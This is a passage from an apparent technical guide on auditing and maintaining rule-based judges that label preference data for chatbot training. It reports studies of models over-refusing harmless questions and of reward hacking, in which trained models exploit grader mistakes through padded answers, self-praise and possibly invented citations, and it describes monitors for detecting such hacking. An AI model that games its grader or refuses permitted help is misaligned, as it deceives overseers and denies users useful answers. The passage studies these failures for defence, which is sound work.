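Some of the test pairs need human labels. If the rule-based judge labels all of them, a low error shows only that the reward model reproduces the judge's labels, including its mistakes. Liu and colleagues trained reward models on labels from language models but chose the best version of each by its accuracy on pairs that people had verified.

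Judging pairs is also easier than the task the reward model will face in reinforcement learning, where the chatbot can learn to produce the rare answers that the reward model overrates. Liu and colleagues found that reward models that improved from about 80 to over 90 on RewardBench's pairs often did no better on other tests. An inexpensive check is to have the current chatbot write 100 answers to each of a few hundred prompts, select the answer to each prompt that the reward model scores highest, and have the rule-based judge and a few people review the selected answers. If these include vetoed answers or needless refusals, the preference data needs fixing before reinforcement learning begins.

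## Auditing the rules and the labels

If a chatbot trained on a judge's labels refuses harmless questions, the team has to find out which labels taught it to refuse and why those labels were wrong. The rules may contradict each other, they may not cover the case, or the grader may have supplied a wrong fact, for example that a history question asks for instructions. If the rules are written as logic, a program can find every contradiction and gap. People have to read the prompts and answers to find the wrong facts.

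Lyu and Rahmani's *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* introduces Symbolic Preference Labeling, a labelling method that allows all three checks.

### From attributes to a label

A language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, fills in ten attributes. Six are the prompt attributes described earlier, which cover the topic, the framing and any request for a method or steps. The other four describe an answer: whether it mainly refuses, gives useful information, includes warnings, and offers resources such as a crisis line. Eight hand-written rules, numbered R1 to R9 without R4, turn the attributes into verdicts. Six of them fit in a grid:

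| Prompt | Answer refuses | Answer gives useful information |
|---|---|---|
| Benign topic | Unjustified refusal (R1) | Helpful compliance (R6) |
| Sensitive topic with a framing, no method or steps | Unjustified refusal (R2) | Helpful compliance (R7) |
| Sensitive topic, asks for a method or steps | Justified refusal (R3) | Harmful compliance (R5) |
| Sensitive topic, no framing, method or steps | No rule | No rule |
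| Outside the listed topics | No rule | No rule |

R8 gives the verdict "partial compliance" to any answer that neither refuses nor contains anything useful. R9 classifies a refusal on self-harm as justified if it offers resources, unless the prompt belongs in the second row. R9 therefore fills part of the gap in the fourth row.

The labeller then compares the two verdicts using a fixed ranking. Helpful compliance gets 4, justified refusal 3, partial compliance 2, unjustified refusal 1 and harmful compliance 0. The labeller drops a pair if the ranks are equal or if either answer matches no rule.

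For each pair, the labeller saves a recorded derivation consisting of the attributes, the rules that applied, the verdicts and the ranking. Anyone with these records can recompute the label without the language model. Lyu and Rahmani did this for their 481 candidate pairs and reproduced all 465 labels and all 16 exclusions. This shows that the training data match the records, but the test would succeed even if every attribute were wrong.

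### How one wrong attribute reverses a label

Suppose a pupil writes, "For my history class, how did people use poison in Renaissance murders?" Answer A declines to discuss poisoning. Answer B explains the politics behind some famous cases and why they were hard to prove. The table compares a correct reading of the prompt with one that contains a single error:

| Record | Correct reading | One error |
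|---|---|---|
| Topic | Chemistry and biology | Chemistry and biology |
| Educational framing | yes | yes |
| Historical framing | yes | yes |
| Fictional framing | no | no |
| Asks for a specific method | no | no |
| Asks for ordered steps | no | **yes** |
| Verdict on A (refuses) | Unjustified refusal, R2, rank 1 | Justified refusal, R3, rank 3 |
| Verdict on B (explains) | Helpful compliance, R7, rank 4 | Harmful compliance, R5, rank 0 |
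| Preferred answer | B | A |

The winner leads by three ranks in both columns, so a filter that removes close pairs would keep the wrong label.

A reviewer can trace the record backwards to see why a refusal was preferred to a history lesson. R3 and R5 apply only to requests for a method or steps. The prompt is recorded as "no" for method and "yes" for steps, but the steps attribute is defined as a request for "an explicit ordered procedure", which the pupil didn't make. The reviewer corrects that entry and recomputes the labels of all pairs that share the prompt.

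### Checking for contradictions and gaps

Lyu and Rahmani checked the rules for contradictions using Z3, a solver that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The eight rules form 28 pairs, three of which can't conflict because both rules give the same verdict. For each of the other 25, they used Z3 to prove that no combination of attributes triggers both rules. For example, R2 and R3 can't both apply because R3 requires a request for a method or steps and R2 requires that there be no such request.

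Ten topics and nine yes-or-no attributes allow 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 combinations. A second program, written without the solver, gave the same verdicts on all of them. With so few combinations, a simple loop could have found every conflict. A solver becomes necessary for larger rule sets, since 30 more yes-or-no attributes would raise the number to over 5 trillion.

No rule applies to 476 of the 5,120 combinations (9%). Of these, 384 involve a topic outside the list, and the other 92 involve a plain question on a sensitive topic. The 9% doesn't predict how often the labeller will abstain in practice, because some combinations are far more common than others. In the 481 pairs, no rule applied to 7 of 836 answers. That rate is probably too low for ordinary traffic, because Lyu and Rahmani selected prompts for which an earlier version of the labeller could produce a label.

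Rules can pass both checks and still be bad. R5 treats any useful answer to a request for a dangerous method as harmful, even if the answer describes a safe alternative. The attributes don't record whether an answer gives the dangerous method or a safe alternative, so no solver can find this problem.

### Rules written in prose

A solver can't check a principle written in prose, such as "assume best intentions". *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) looked for contradictions among such principles by generating over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two reasonable values. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising the board a 50% saving, with no caveats. Twelve models answered the requests, and their answers diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of them.

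The researchers then checked answers from five OpenAI models against the company's 2025 Model Spec. All five models violated the spec on 9.7% of the requests where their answers differed most, compared with 0.7% where they differed least. When five different answers all break the rules, the rules may be impossible to satisfy. Some requests, for example, put the principle of assuming good intentions in conflict with a safety restriction.

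The same method finds gaps in the rules. One user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence. Every model refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. All the answers complied with the Model Spec, so a judge relying on it would have no basis for preferring the more helpful ones.

Three models judged compliance and agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.42). In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the chatbot supplied it. One judge identified nothing false in the curriculum, while another marked the omission itself as a breach of factual accuracy. Zhang and colleagues checked such disagreements and concluded that most came from different readings of the rules, not carelessness. A team whose rules are written in prose can have several models label the same pairs and use the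 disputed ones to decide which rules need a clearer definition or another example.

### Errors in the attributes

To measure the accuracy of the prompt attributes, Lyu and Rahmani had six people label 200 prompts and took the most common answer as the reference. They left out ties and prompts for which the model gave no valid output:

| Attribute | Model's accuracy | Wrong "yes" | Wrong "no" | Agreement among the six people (Fleiss' kappa) |
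|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional framing | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Historical framing | 96.9% | 6 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Specific method | 93.7% | 9 | 2 | 0.46 |
| Topic | 78.6% | – | – | 0.83 |
| Educational framing | 78.5% | 36 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Ordered steps | 76.4% | 43 | 0 | 0.45 |

All 43 errors on ordered steps are false positives, the same kind of error that made the poison label unreliable. The model reported a request for steps 73 times, and 59% of those reports were wrong when checked against the human reference.

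The effect of a wrong entry depends on the other attributes. Lyu and Rahmani recomputed the 465 labels after changing one attribute at a time. In 93 of the training pairs, as in the poison example, a sensitive prompt had a framing and asked for no method or steps. Wrongly marking a request for steps would have reversed all 93 labels. But changing the existing "yes" entries for steps to "no" reversed only 2 of 109 labels, mainly because the model had usually marked a specific method as well. The many wrong entries for steps may therefore have done little damage to this dataset, though the test can't rule out damage from prompts on which the model got both attributes wrong.

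The topic has more influence. Changing it from benign to sensitive reversed 133 of 282 labels and left another 53 without a rule. The 78.6% figure understates the model's accuracy on topics, because the human labellers had four topics to choose from and the model had ten. A prompt about fraud could count as an error if people filed it under illegal activity and the model under deception. The rules depend mostly on whether the topic is benign or sensitive, and the model disagreed with people about that on only 14 of 187 prompts.

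These results concern the reading of prompts. Lyu and Rahmani had no human labels for the four attributes that describe answers.

The model also failed to give a valid output for eight of the 200 prompts. All eight were among the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm, and the model declined them and encouraged the user to seek help instead of filling in the attributes. Its success rate was therefore 96% overall but only 64% on this group, one of the most sensitive. None of the 356 prompts behind the 481 candidate pairs failed in this way, but a team that silently dropped such failures from a larger dataset would lose many of its examples of how to respond to someone at risk.

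*SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify answers to harmful prompts in English and Somali. The model declined 34 of 800 classifications, so Dahir labelled those by hand and recorded that a person had done so.

An audit that looks only at averages can also miss a useless rule. In *PROBE* (2026), a study of whether AI agents follow written policies, a model judge reported violations in 77% of 207 cases, while people found them in 20%. On one policy that the study classed as critical, every violation the judge reported was a false alarm.

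### Readings that change with the answer or the model

In the earlier version of the labeller, the language model filled in all ten attributes at once from the prompt and one answer, so it filled in the prompt's attributes twice per pair, once with each answer. In 291 of the 481 pairs, the two results differed in at least one prompt attribute. The topic differed in 187 pairs and the request for steps in 122.

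Mixed readings of a prompt can produce absurd labels. Suppose the model marks the poison question as a request for steps only when the question is shown with the explanation. The explanation is then harmful compliance, with rank 0, and the refusal is unjustified, with rank 1. The refusal wins, although one classification implies that the chatbot should have answered and the other implies that it shouldn't have. Before Lyu and Rahmani selected their 481 pairs, 104 of 1,247 pairs had labels of this kind. Reading each prompt once, without an answer, makes such labels impossible. It reversed 65 of the labels on the 481 pairs, but nobody has checked which version of those 65 is right.

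Labels can change when a different model assigns the prompt attributes. With prompt attributes from GLM-4.5-Air, 409 of the 465 labels stayed the same, 46 reversed and 10 no longer had an applicable rule. With Mistral-Large, 40 reversed and 29 no longer had an applicable rule. When the other models supplied only the answer attributes, some pairs became ties but no label reversed, so most of the uncertainty is about what the user wants. All three models agreed on all six attributes for only 26% of a further 2,572 prompts. Llama marked 1,382 of them as educational, while Mistral marked 276.

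*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) found a similar effect with written principles. Different models agreed 82.8% of the time on whether a principle applied and 72.2% on which answer it favoured. Part of this disagreement is noise, because a single model agreed with its own earlier verdicts on the same two questions only 87.0% and 80.5% of the time.

The wording of a rule can also affect a judge's verdicts. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) reworded a safety policy without changing its meaning, as three people confirmed, and counted how many verdicts changed. They then subtracted the changes that occurred when they reran the original wording. After this subtraction, moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts. GPT-5.4-mini changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts after a rewording, but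 it changed 6.8% when they reran the original wording, so the rewording itself had little effect.

A judge that ignored the policy would pass this test perfectly, so Weng and colleagues also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change many verdicts from unsafe to safe. The swap changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, nearly always in that direction. A team can run both tests on its attribute definitions.

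### Comparison with a direct judge

Lyu and Rahmani also used the same Llama model as a direct judge. It received a prompt, one answer and a plain-English version of the eight rules, and returned a verdict without recording any attributes. They then trained Gemma-4-12B on 443 pairs by direct preference optimization, five times with each set of labels. The test used 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and 655 toxic prompts:

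| Source of the labels | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (the untrained model) | 45.2% | 86.1% |
| Direct judge | 45.6% | 84.8% |
| Rules, with a new reading of the prompt for each answer | 44.6% | 85.1% |
| Rules, with one shared reading of the prompt | 40.5% | 85.0% |

With the shared reading, over-refusal was 5.1 percentage points lower with the rules than with the direct judge, a difference of about 67 of the 1,319 prompts. There was no detectable difference on toxic prompts.

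The rules alone account for little of this gain. With a new reading of the prompt for each answer, they beat the direct judge by only 1.0 point, and the other 4.1 points came with the switch to a shared reading. That switch also changed the instructions and the output format, so sharing the reading may not account for all 4.1 points. A direct judge that had to settle on one reading of each prompt before judging its answers might do as well, but Lyu and Rahmani didn't test this.

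The direct judge does seem to need such a step. In 295 of the 443 pairs, it called one answer helpful compliance and the other a justified refusal. The rules in its instructions don't allow both verdicts for the same prompt. The helpful answer still wins, so a reviewer who looked only at the labels might not notice the contradiction. Any team with a direct judge can search its verdicts for such contradictions.

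It is less clear why the direct judge's labels led to more refusals. The judge chose a refusal in only 11 of the 443 pairs, compared with 84 for the rules with a shared reading, so one might have expected its labels to produce the less cautious model.

The comparison has other limits. It used only pairs that the rule-based labeller had selected, and Lyu and Rahmani dropped those the judge scored as ties. They designed the comparison after seeing their main results, and call it exploratory. The judge didn't receive the attribute definitions. A program counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I can't help" in the first 400 characters, so the test doesn't show whether the remaining answers were any good. They trained only one model, without a separate reward model, so the gain might be different in a system that trains one first.

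### An audit routine

**What to log.** A reviewer should be able to reconstruct any label, including those the judge decided not to give. That requires:

- the exact prompt and answers
- every attribute or proposition, with the grader's raw output
- the grader's version, instructions and settings
- the version of the rules, the rule that applied to each answer, and the final label
- the reason for every dropped pair, such as a tie, a gap in the rules or a failed output
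- whether a model or a person supplied each entry

Lyu and Rahmani store each reading of a prompt under a code calculated from the prompt's exact text and the grader's full configuration, so the program can't reuse an old reading by mistake if anyone changes the model or its instructions. For the direct judge, they kept the verdicts but only hashes of the raw outputs, which can confirm that a text is unchanged but can't restore it.

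A plain random sample contains few pairs from rare scenarios. Only 10 of Lyu and Rahmani's 465 pairs concern self-harm, so a random 100 would contain about two. It is better to draw up to a fixed number from each scenario, such as 50, and report each error rate separately. The team then has to weight the scenarios by size to estimate the overall rate. If 2% of labels are wrong in a scenario with 90% of the pairs and 20% are wrong in one with the other 10%, the overall rate is 3.8%, not the simple average of 11%.

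The sample should also include enough examples of each verdict. Dahir checked 10% of the classifications, balanced across seven kinds of harm, and agreed with the model on all 74 that it had labelled. But only six of those answers complied with a harmful request, and a model that misjudged a third of such answers would still get all six right about 9% of the time. Dropped pairs and failed outputs need their own samples because they never reach the training data, so checking that data won't reveal them.

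People should label every case where the grader declines or fails. They should also review cases where a second model's reading would change the label. In Lyu and Rahmani's data, 91 of the 465 labels changed or disappeared when the prompt attributes came from at least one of the two other models. Reviewing those 91 is manageable, whereas reviewing every prompt on which the models differed in any attribute would have meant reading 280 of 356 prompts. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a project on historical documents, likewise sends people the cases on which independent models disagree. Models can make the same mistake, so the team still needs the random samples from each scenario.

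The grader's stated confidence is a poor way to choose which cases people should check. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) had GPT-5.6-terra predict the rolls of 500 loaded dice from written descriptions. Its stated confidence was 91 out of 100 when the description contained no useful information, and 15 when the description made its predictions almost exact. Lail then compared ways of choosing which tenth of 3,113 sentence pairs to send to people. Choosing by a statistical estimate of the model's ignorance removed 83% more error than choosing by total uncertainty, but choosing the pairs with the fewest human labels did about as well as the estimate. A team can start by sending people the scenarios that have had the fewest human checks.

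Reviewers should give their own answer before they see the judge's verdict. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) with 410 people labelling the themes of conversations. Those who saw a model's suggestions often adopted them and felt more confident, but worked no faster. When the researchers used the resulting labels to grade the model, its measured accuracy rose. An audit that begins with the judge's verdict can therefore make the judge look better than it is. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels personal attributes of speakers, avoids this by showing people the model's output only after their first judgement.

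When reviewers disagree, more labels may not help. The six people in Lyu and Rahmani's test agreed least on educational framing, with a kappa of 0.30, and 20 of the 200 prompts ended in a tie. Two people's forms had a single box for this attribute, while the other four had separate boxes for education and research. The team should first write a clearer definition and have people label a new sample with it. If they still disagree, the team can leave the disputed pairs out of training.

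## Maintaining the rules as models learn to exploit them

Rules go out of date for two reasons. The team may change its policy, so some labels that used to be right are now wrong. Or the model in training may find answers that satisfy a rule's wording but miss its purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. A team knows when it changes its policy and can follow a fixed procedure. Reward hacking is harder to notice because the judge's scores go up while it happens.

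### When the policy changes

In Mu and colleagues' rules, a refusal that cites a policy ranks below one that doesn't. Suppose a team wants an exception for users who ask which rule their request would break. One stored prompt reads "Write me a malware program in C++, or tell me which rule stops you." Answer A is "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." Answer B adds "Our usage policy bans writing malware." A wins under the old rule, and B should win under the new one. The team has 10,000 stored pairs of refusals, and it makes the change in six steps:

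1. Save the rules as a new version, with the date, the reason and the approver's name, and keep the old version with its labels.
2. Rerun the gold set. The old set may contain no users who ask for a rule, so people first add some, along with near misses such as a question about a shop's refund policy.
3. Relabel the stored answers. The grader reads each prompt once to find users who ask for a rule. The judge has already recorded whether each answer cites a policy, so code can recompute the labels.
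4. List every label that changed.
5. Have people read the changed pairs.
6. Retrain the reward model, then the chatbot.

Suppose the user asked for a rule in 200 pairs. The winner reverses in 120 of them, 50 keep the same winner, and 30 become ties. Reviewers read the 150 changed pairs and find 15 prompts that mention a policy in another sense, such as one about malware that evades a company's security policy. They add an example to the definition and repeat the procedure from step 2.

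None of the other 9,800 labels should change, so any change among them points to a bug. This check works only if the judge reuses its stored verdicts. Regrading everything would add random changes, because a grader doesn't always repeat its own verdicts.

Human labels are harder to update because they record only which answer won, so nobody can calculate what the labeller would have chosen under a different rule. A rule-based judge avoids little work for this exception, since a classifier could find the 200 prompts and people could compare those answers again. It avoids much more for a change like dropping the rule about apologies, which could require people to compare all 10,000 pairs again but requires no new grader calls with the judge.

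The reward model still needs retraining on the whole relabelled set, because editing the rules doesn't change the preference it learned from the old labels. If it were trained further on only the 120 reversed pairs, it could learn that every refusal should cite a policy, since the answer that cites one wins in all of them. The team should test the exception separately because it affects only 1.2% of the labels. If few stored refusals name a policy, the team also has to generate more, since relabelling can't supply missing answers.

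### How a model exploits a grader

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's apparent progress comes from the grader's mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by direct reward on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they did one run with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and one with a strong grader (GPT-OSS-120B).

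Every 25 training steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 regraded the model's answers to 300 test prompts, using the same rubrics as the training grader. The panel's verdicts had no effect on training. The researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader had marked as failed at one check and met at the next. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members judged unmet.

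| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak grader, the training score rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. The medical model's score on HealthBench, which was not used in training, peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong grader, the score reached 0.316 and was still rising at the end. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak grader about as much as the small one.

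The rates cover only new credits, where a grader's random errors are concentrated, so a rate of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of all credits were wrong. A rate can also rise simply because real improvements become rarer. The widening gap between the two scores is better evidence of exploitation.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36.0% of them, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. In 34.6%, the grader treated something implied or missing as if the answer had stated it. In the other 29.4%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria into single propositions should prevent many of the errors in the largest group, though the researchers didn't test this.

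### When the rubric is at fault

A better grader doesn't help if the rubric leaves out something important. To find such cases, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical model trained with the strong grader against the untrained model, with and without the rubrics. With the rubrics, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, the same judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, training had changed the ratings as follows:

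| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly reward including things. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and 8.6% was for avoiding faults or for claims whose truth the grader had to check. It is easier to list what an answer should contain than every way it could go wrong. Training raised the share of "include" criteria that the model met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers grew longer and contained more false claims.

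This evidence is correlational, since the researchers didn't train a model on rebalanced rubrics. All the verdicts came from language models. Still, the result fits the medical experiment on weighted sums described earlier, and it suggests a check. A team can regularly have people or outside models compare the current chatbot with an earlier version without seeing the rules. If the rule score rises while overall preference for the current chatbot falls, the rules are probably incomplete.

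### An early-warning signal

A panel of three large models is expensive to run throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose the self-internalization gap, a signal that needs only the model in training. The model writes ten answers to each prompt with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then compute how probable those answers are under the same model with and without the rubric:

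$$\Delta = \operatorname{mean}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, C)\big]$$

Here π is the model in training, x is the prompt, C is the rubric and y is an answer. The logarithms are averaged over tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the average is −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.3. As the gap approaches zero, the model's behaviour without the rubric gets closer to its behaviour with it.

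Within each of the four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak grader, the gap came closest to zero partway through training, within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, and then levelled off or widened. The training grader's score kept rising almost to the end, so someone watching only that score would have had no reason to stop.

A turning point is visible only after it has passed, so a team has to save earlier versions of the model and go back to one. The signal also can't detect a bad rubric, because it measures only how well the model has learned to follow the rubric. With the strong grader, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though judges without the rubrics preferred the untrained model. Each setup had only one training run.

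### Biases planted on purpose

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly when hacking began or which bias caused it. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted biases in a judge to find out. Their system, CHERRL, scores each answer normally, then adds 0.5 if the answer has one chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. They trained Qwen3-4B eight times, once per bias on instruction-following prompts and once per bias on medical prompts, and separately recorded the score without the bonus.

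Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. It started at the first step where the bonus had clearly raised the average score and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

| Prompts | Rewarded feature | Hacking begins at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | A format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
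| Medical | A blessing | 68 | 1.02 |
| Medical | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |

The odds ratio, calculated from the first 60 steps, is above 1 if the feature was more common in good answers and below 1 if it was more common in bad ones. For each kind of prompt, the model exploited features with higher ratios sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on good answers also reinforces the features that tend to accompany them. A team could therefore start by checking whether its grader overrates features that are already common in good answers, such as headings.

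Self-praise took more than 450 steps to appear, so a short trial run can't show that a set of rules is safe. It also did the most damage. The medical model trained with the biased judge scored 36.1 on HealthBench, down from 42.8 before training, while the one trained with the unbiased judge scored 47.4. A general test can miss this damage. The instruction-following model trained to praise itself fell from 31.7 to 23.7 on IFBench, which tests instruction following, but its score on Arena-Hard barely changed, from 10.3 to 10.5.

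Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for the start of hacking in training logs. It compares early answers with later ones, using the prompts, total scores and rubrics, but has no access to the separate bonus. The best version's estimate of when hacking began was off by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

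### Three ways to update the rules

Huang and colleagues updated Rubicon's rules between training stages. They examined answers from early runs that had suspiciously high scores, sorted them into recurring patterns, and wrote a defence rubric for all later stages. The veto on praise described earlier comes from this rubric. It defines praise narrowly: "This is a great question" counts as opening praise, but "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field" doesn't, because it praises the field. The grader must copy out the offending text, which makes its verdict easy to check. The researchers didn't measure the rubric's separate effect in any run.

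A fixed set of rules can't cover tricks that the model learns later. When Li and colleagues trained a model with a fixed rubric, its win rate against reference answers peaked around step 100. Adding two general rules against tricks delayed the decline, but the win rate still started to fall after about 220 steps.

CARE revises the rules throughout training. At every step, it compares the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with a reference answer that GPT-4.1 wrote in advance. If the top answer earned a point through a trick, a language model rewrites the exploited criterion or adds a constraint that acts as a veto. For example, after the model being trained answered an Arabic prompt in a mixture of Arabic and Chinese characters, CARE added a constraint that only Arabic was allowed. If there is no trick, the language model finds the most important difference in quality and turns it into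 a stricter criterion.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 10.8 on Arena-Hard 2.0 when trained with CARE and 5.3 when trained with a fixed rubric. On InfoBench, the scores were 86.7 and 83.3. In tests on the base version of the model, only CARE's win rate was still rising after 300 steps. The win rate levelled off early with only the repairs, while with only the stricter criteria it rose quickly, then fell after about step 200.

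A stricter criterion can create a new loophole. For a question about music and plant growth, CARE tightened a criterion from "specific studies" to at least two named studies or experiments. A model could meet this by inventing two, and a grader that can't look them up would give it the point.

*AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a core of rules whose text can't change and lets a language model revise the rest. The system stores its analyses of answers, a summary of each training step, and a record of every rule change. Before an update, it retrieves the last four summaries and searches the older records for similar problems. It can then add, reword, reweight, merge, split or delete rules.

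In one of their examples, a user who missed a dose of amoxicillin, an antibiotic, asks whether to double the next one. The chatbot refused to advise and told the user to contact a doctor. The old rules gave 1 point for avoiding harm, 1 for avoiding dosing changes, 0.75 for recommending a professional, 0.5 for cautious language and 0.75 for practical next steps. The refusal could earn 3.25 points, while a useful answer would get only 3.00 if the grader treated "skip the missed dose" as a dosing change.

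According to the records, an earlier, general penalty for refusing had made the model too direct about dangerous doses. AMARIS therefore made a narrower change. It allowed standard low-risk advice and reduced the points for recommending a professional to 0.4 and for cautious language to 0.25. It also added 0.9 points for standard guidance with warning signs and subtracted 0.75 for refusing a harmless question without next steps or a specific reason. The refusal now gets at most 1.90 points and the useful answer 4.30.

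Wu and colleagues also tested whether the rules need to change during training. These results are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with one shared set of rules:

| Rules used in training | GPQA-Diamond (science) | HealthBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, never changed | 38.9 | 33.7 | 57.1 |
| Updated without stored records | 39.1 | 33.9 | 57.4 |
| Final version, used from the start | 40.9 | 35.5 | 59.9 |
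| Updated with stored records | 41.2 | 35.5 | 60.3 |

Most of the gain came from having better rules, and changing them during training added little. This is encouraging for pair labelling, where the rules stay fixed while the judge labels a dataset. A team could develop its rules in a trial run, review the final version, and use it to relabel stored answers. However, these results come from direct-reward training, and nobody has tested this approach for pair labelling.

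### Dangers of automatic updates

Li and colleagues warn that methods that only add rules accumulate contradictions and grade less accurately. In their tests, one such method scored 80.4 on InfoBench, below the 83.3 of a fixed rubric, though it did better on Arena-Hard. CARE can rewrite a flawed rule, but it can also keep adding vetoes, each with its own false alarms. AMARIS controls growth better because it can merge and delete rules. Its stored records also reduced the number of changes undone within eight steps from 118 to 75 across three training runs.

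The rules can also drift away from the original policy, even if the list stays short. In AMARIS, the average number of adaptable rules of each kind changed as follows:

| Kind of rule | Steps 1–80 | Steps 161–240 | Steps 321–400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 5.95 | 4.75 | 3.85 |
| Safety | 4.00 | 3.00 | 2.20 |
| Bonuses for optional qualities | 1.05 | 6.35 | 6.55 |
| All adaptable rules | 20.10 | 25.35 | 22.75 |

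Wu and colleagues describe this as a shift from basic compliance to higher quality. The shift may be reasonable under direct reward, where the model has already learned the basics. A new reward model trained only on labels from the final rules would never have learned the basics, so it might not penalise a mistake that the deleted rules covered. The fixed core prevents this only for the rules it contains, and in the amoxicillin example it contained one rule, against harmful medical advice.

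The model that updates the rules may also make the same mistakes as the grader. In CARE, Qwen2.5-72B both grades the answers and revises the rules. AMARIS uses two OpenAI models, GPT-OSS-120B to grade and GPT-5.1 to revise. If both models treat an implied statement as an explicit one, the updater won't detect when the chatbot exploits that mistake. An outside reference, such as the answers CARE uses for comparison, helps. Using an updater from a different company should help too, although models from different companies also share errors.

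### Approving and deleting rules

A language model can propose changes, but people should approve them before they affect a released chatbot. Li and colleagues themselves recommend human review before anyone uses CARE where the stakes are high. A sensible division of the work is:

| Change | Who approves it |
|---|---|
| Clearer wording that leaves the gold-set verdicts and labels the same | The engineer who maintains the judge |
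| A new proposition or a different weight | The rule writers, after reading the changed labels |
| A veto, a rule about when to refuse, or any change to the fixed core | The people responsible for the content policy |

Nobody can do this for every automatic edit. AMARIS made 3,480 edits in three runs of 400 steps, or nearly three per step. But updating every eight steps worked almost as well as updating at every step, and scores differed by at most 0.7 points on all seven benchmarks. So the team can delay updates a little, although Wu and colleagues didn't test intervals longer than eight steps. With pair labelling, the team can review all the changes together before it relabels the data.

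A team should delete a rule when the policy no longer supports it, when another rule fully covers it, or when it mostly produces false alarms that rewording can't fix. In one AMARIS run, three rules rewarded the presence, completeness and heading of a final-answer section. The model repeated its answer under several headings, which could earn it all three rewards. AMARIS replaced the three rules with one that requires a single complete section and is worth the same total of 3.5 points.

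A rule that every answer already satisfies may still be useful. To find out what it does, the team can remove it from a copy of the rules, relabel the stored answers, and see which labels change. If none do, the team can delete an ordinary style rule but should keep a safety rule, because the stored answers may contain no violations. Keeping the rule adds one check per answer and doesn't affect which answer wins when both satisfy it.

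## How the labels compare with human ones

Human labellers disagree with one another, which makes it hard to tell whether a rule-based judge's labels are good enough to replace theirs. The contractors who compared answers for InstructGPT agreed with one another on about 73% of pairs, so a judge that matches one contractor's choices 73% of the time does as well as a second contractor would.

### What an agreement rate means

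Suppose every pair has a truly better answer, and each labeller independently finds it with probability p. Two labellers agree if both are right or both are wrong:

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.73 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.84$$

If human labellers are right 84% of the time, even a perfect judge would match their choices only 84% of the time. A judge that matched 78% of their choices would be correct about 91% of the time, more often than the labellers.

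The 73% agreement could also come from people who never make mistakes. If 84% of people prefer one answer in each pair and 16% sincerely prefer the other, two people picked at random again agree 73% of the time. In that case neither side is wrong, and a judge that always sides with the majority overrides the minority's taste. A team can tell the two cases apart by giving the same labellers some of the same pairs a few weeks later. People who guessed will change their answers much more often than people with a settled preference.

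People still disagree when they work from written criteria. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to Chinese legal questions using a rubric for each question. In a double-blind check, people agreed with one another on 79.2% of pairs and with the automatic labels on 79.9%. Agreement between people ranged from 65% for analysing facts and evidence to 96% for drafting legal documents. The check covered only 5% of the pairs, so the figures for individual task types are rough.

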